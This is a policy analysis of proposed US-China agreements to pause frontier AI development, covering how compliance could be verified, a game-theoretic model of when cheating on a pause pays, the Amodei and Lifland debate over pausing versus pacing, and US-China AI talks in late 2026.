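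Finding a data centre doesn't reveal whether its chips are serving customers or training a stronger model. To tell the difference, inspectors would need records of what ran on the chips, and each country would want proof that the records were complete. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which looks at how the United States could make credible commitments on its own, lists several technical problems that researchers still need to solve before countries can prove such things to each other about their AI systems.

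Embedded evaluators could answer many of these questions by watching from inside a lab. But Washington would be reluctant to let Chinese inspectors into Anthropic, and Beijing would be just as reluctant to let Americans into DeepSeek. Gan cites work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. A neutral technical body might reduce this problem, though its inspectors would still learn things that both governments want to keep secret.

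Research is harder to monitor than hardware. A better training method could let a lab build a dangerous model on a cluster too small for inspectors to notice. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) therefore considers how a body staffed by the signatory countries could check compliance with limits on research, though it leaves open which research a treaty should ban. Researchers can share ideas in conversation, so inspectors could at best slow secret research and make it riskier.

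For now, the two governments could realistically exchange lists of their large data centres and let inspectors visit them. They could also agree to turn some chips off, although this would cost the chips' owners a lot of revenue. Inspectors could confirm, without seeing any software, that a building was drawing almost no power. Neither government has a proven way to show that a busy data centre is doing only permitted work. An early agreement would therefore be easier to check if it limited large amounts of hardware than if it banned particular capabilities.

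Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop frontier AI, before agreeing on whether to use it. Employees of AI companies asked for something similar in July. Barnett and Scher favour an eventual halt, which they think could last decades, but they concede that it would be difficult to implement and is "not a complete strategy".

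### What cheating would gain

A country that cheats gains time. In Gan's model, the country behind advances by doing its own research and learning from the leader. It starts six months behind, and 81% of its initial progress comes from learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn as it catches up, so it needs 12 months to close the six-month gap. Gan took the six and 12 months from the AI Futures Project and calculated the 81% as the amount of copying that would make them consistent, so it is not a measurement of China.

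Now suppose that both countries agree to pause. In Gan's example, each gets 2.5 if both comply. A country that secretly advances without an answer from its rival gets 3.2, and the rival gets 0.6. If inspectors catch it in time, the rival restarts and both end up in a race worth 1.0 each. Cheating stops paying once the chance of getting caught, p, is high enough that

3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p ≤ 2.5

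which means that p must be at least 32%. This is a low bar, and it suggests that inspections needn't be anywhere near perfect to discourage cheating. But an attempt would still succeed 68% of the time, which a government worried about its survival might find intolerable.

The inspections become less adequate as the pause goes on, because both countries keep installing chips and a country that starts cheating later can advance faster. In the model, the time the follower would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years. Inspectors then have to find cheating sooner, which costs more. After 18.9 months, the inspections needed to deter the follower cost more than the agreement is worth to either country.

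| Condition | How long the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9 months |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 months |
| Inspections cost twice as much | It cannot hold at all |

Plan A would need its pause to hold for 60 months. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that advances in technology can make deterrence temporary, and Gan calculates how soon that could happen. In Gan's calculation, the time available shrinks only because computing power keeps growing. An agreement to freeze both countries' stocks of chips would stop that growth, but it would require the most thorough chip counting.

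A follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. American chip controls therefore give the United States more time to respond to a Chinese breakout, though the May model suggests that China would be more reluctant to pause if it were further behind.

I would not put much weight on the exact dates. Gan says that no evidence guides the values each country places on survival and control, and the inspection costs are illustrative too. The example also assumes that overtaking a paused leader is valuable in itself. If the follower cheated from the start of a 36-month pause and nobody responded, it would pass the leader's paused level, but the leader would restart on schedule and still reach the final milestone first, in month 39.6. Cheating would then benefit the follower only if it could use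 its temporary lead, for example in a cyberattack or a war.

The benefits of a pause depend heavily on the assumption that the first country to complete its AI programme ends the danger from the other's, perhaps by intervening against it. On that assumption, Gan puts the chance of a global catastrophe at 80% if both countries race, 27% after a 12-month joint pause and 7% after 24 months. If both programmes run to completion, the chance is 79% even after a 24-month pause. An agreement that said when to stop but had no safety rules for restarting could therefore achieve almost nothing.

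### Pause first, or pace at home

Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about how much of this the United States should attempt. In his November essay, Amodei rejects a pause and writes that, although nobody can eliminate the risks of AI, "with the right choices, we can make them very small". Eli Lifland replied for the AI Futures Project the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He welcomes much of Amodei's plan, including embedded evaluators, mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models, but he thinks making the risk very small would take many years, longer than the American lead could cover.

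Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. The government would then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. American labs would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless. They would then go as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down.

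His group's forecasts suggest that the measures Amodei proposes, and those Anthropic has adopted, would gain much less time than this.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model in research | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait 14 days, throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

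Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of pre-training delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The lab can continue other research during the postponement. If he is right, the postponement probably weakened Anthropic's competitive position much less than finishing six weeks late would have, but it also gave safety researchers very little extra time. These figures are medians with wide ranges and come from a model built by one side of the dispute.

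Lifland reads Amodei as believing that a domestic slowdown would probably be enough, though Amodei doesn't say so and his plan includes coordination with China. But Amodei would limit any one-sided slowdown to the length of the American lead. If China refuses to cooperate, his plan works only if labs can make AI safe within that lead, which is roughly two to eight months. This is his weakest premise, because he explains why careful training, testing and safeguards should reduce the risk but not why a few months would be enough to make it very small.

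Gan estimates a 29% chance of catastrophe if the United States alone pauses for 12 months, 7% if both countries pause for two years, and 2.3% if both pause for three. These figures support Lifland less than they appear to, because Gan took both the danger of developing AI at full speed and the benefit of extra time from the AI Futures Project's scenario. Nobody has an independent estimate of how many years of safety research superintelligence would need, and Lifland's "many years" is itself a judgement. A long delay would also postpone the medical and economic benefits that Amodei emphasises.

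The weakest part of Lifland's plan is the idea that pausing first would help produce a deal. In its favour, a pause requires a sacrifice, so Beijing would have more reason to believe it than another speech. Gan's model also suggests that a one-year American pause would reduce the danger almost as much as a joint one, to 29% rather than 27%. The main advantage of an agreement is that a joint pause can last longer.

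But if the United States paused during negotiations, its lead would shrink. China could gain by prolonging the talks, since its labs would be catching up and the United States would have less to offer each month. In Gan's model, a six-month lead lasts 12 months under a full pause. With the same rates of research and copying, a three-month lead lasts about eight months in the simpler version of his formula. The two governments would have to agree on inspections before the lead ran out.

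Lifland's condition for restarting is also vague. China could keep negotiating while its labs worked at full speed, and American officials might argue for months about whether China was determined to race. A pause with a published end date would be harder to exploit. American labs could stop for, say, four months and extend the pause only if China had admitted inspectors to its largest data centres by then. That would limit what the United States could lose while giving China a reason to respond.

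### Talks since September

The two governments have kept talking, but mostly about matters that wouldn't require either to slow down. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) dates the first exchange to trade talks shortly before the September summit. The summit set up a separate dialogue, which Berkowitz reported was due to meet by November.

Bessent said in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations that work on the AI dialogue had begun and that the two countries were setting up a channel to warn each other about incidents. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported his remarks on 11 November in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). As of 17 November, the talks planned for that month had not yet taken place, and officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks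 Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On 23 November, specialists discussed the progress of the dialogue and the channel in Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi said that AI should stay under human control. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations.

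This is the closest the two leaders have come to the ban on obviously dangerous uses that Amodei thought easiest. It could also reduce the danger of war that critics of racing emphasise, if both armed forces keep to it. But the promise would be hard to check, because software that waits for a person's approval can look the same from outside as software that does not. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that some nuclear powers might not keep humans in charge of launch decisions, and cites the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating them.

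Bessent said that the promise had nothing to do with competition and that American labs needed to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips earlier that week. The leaders were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Exchanging lists of data centres there would be more useful for reaching a verified pause than another statement of principle, because inspectors would need those lists before they could check anything else.
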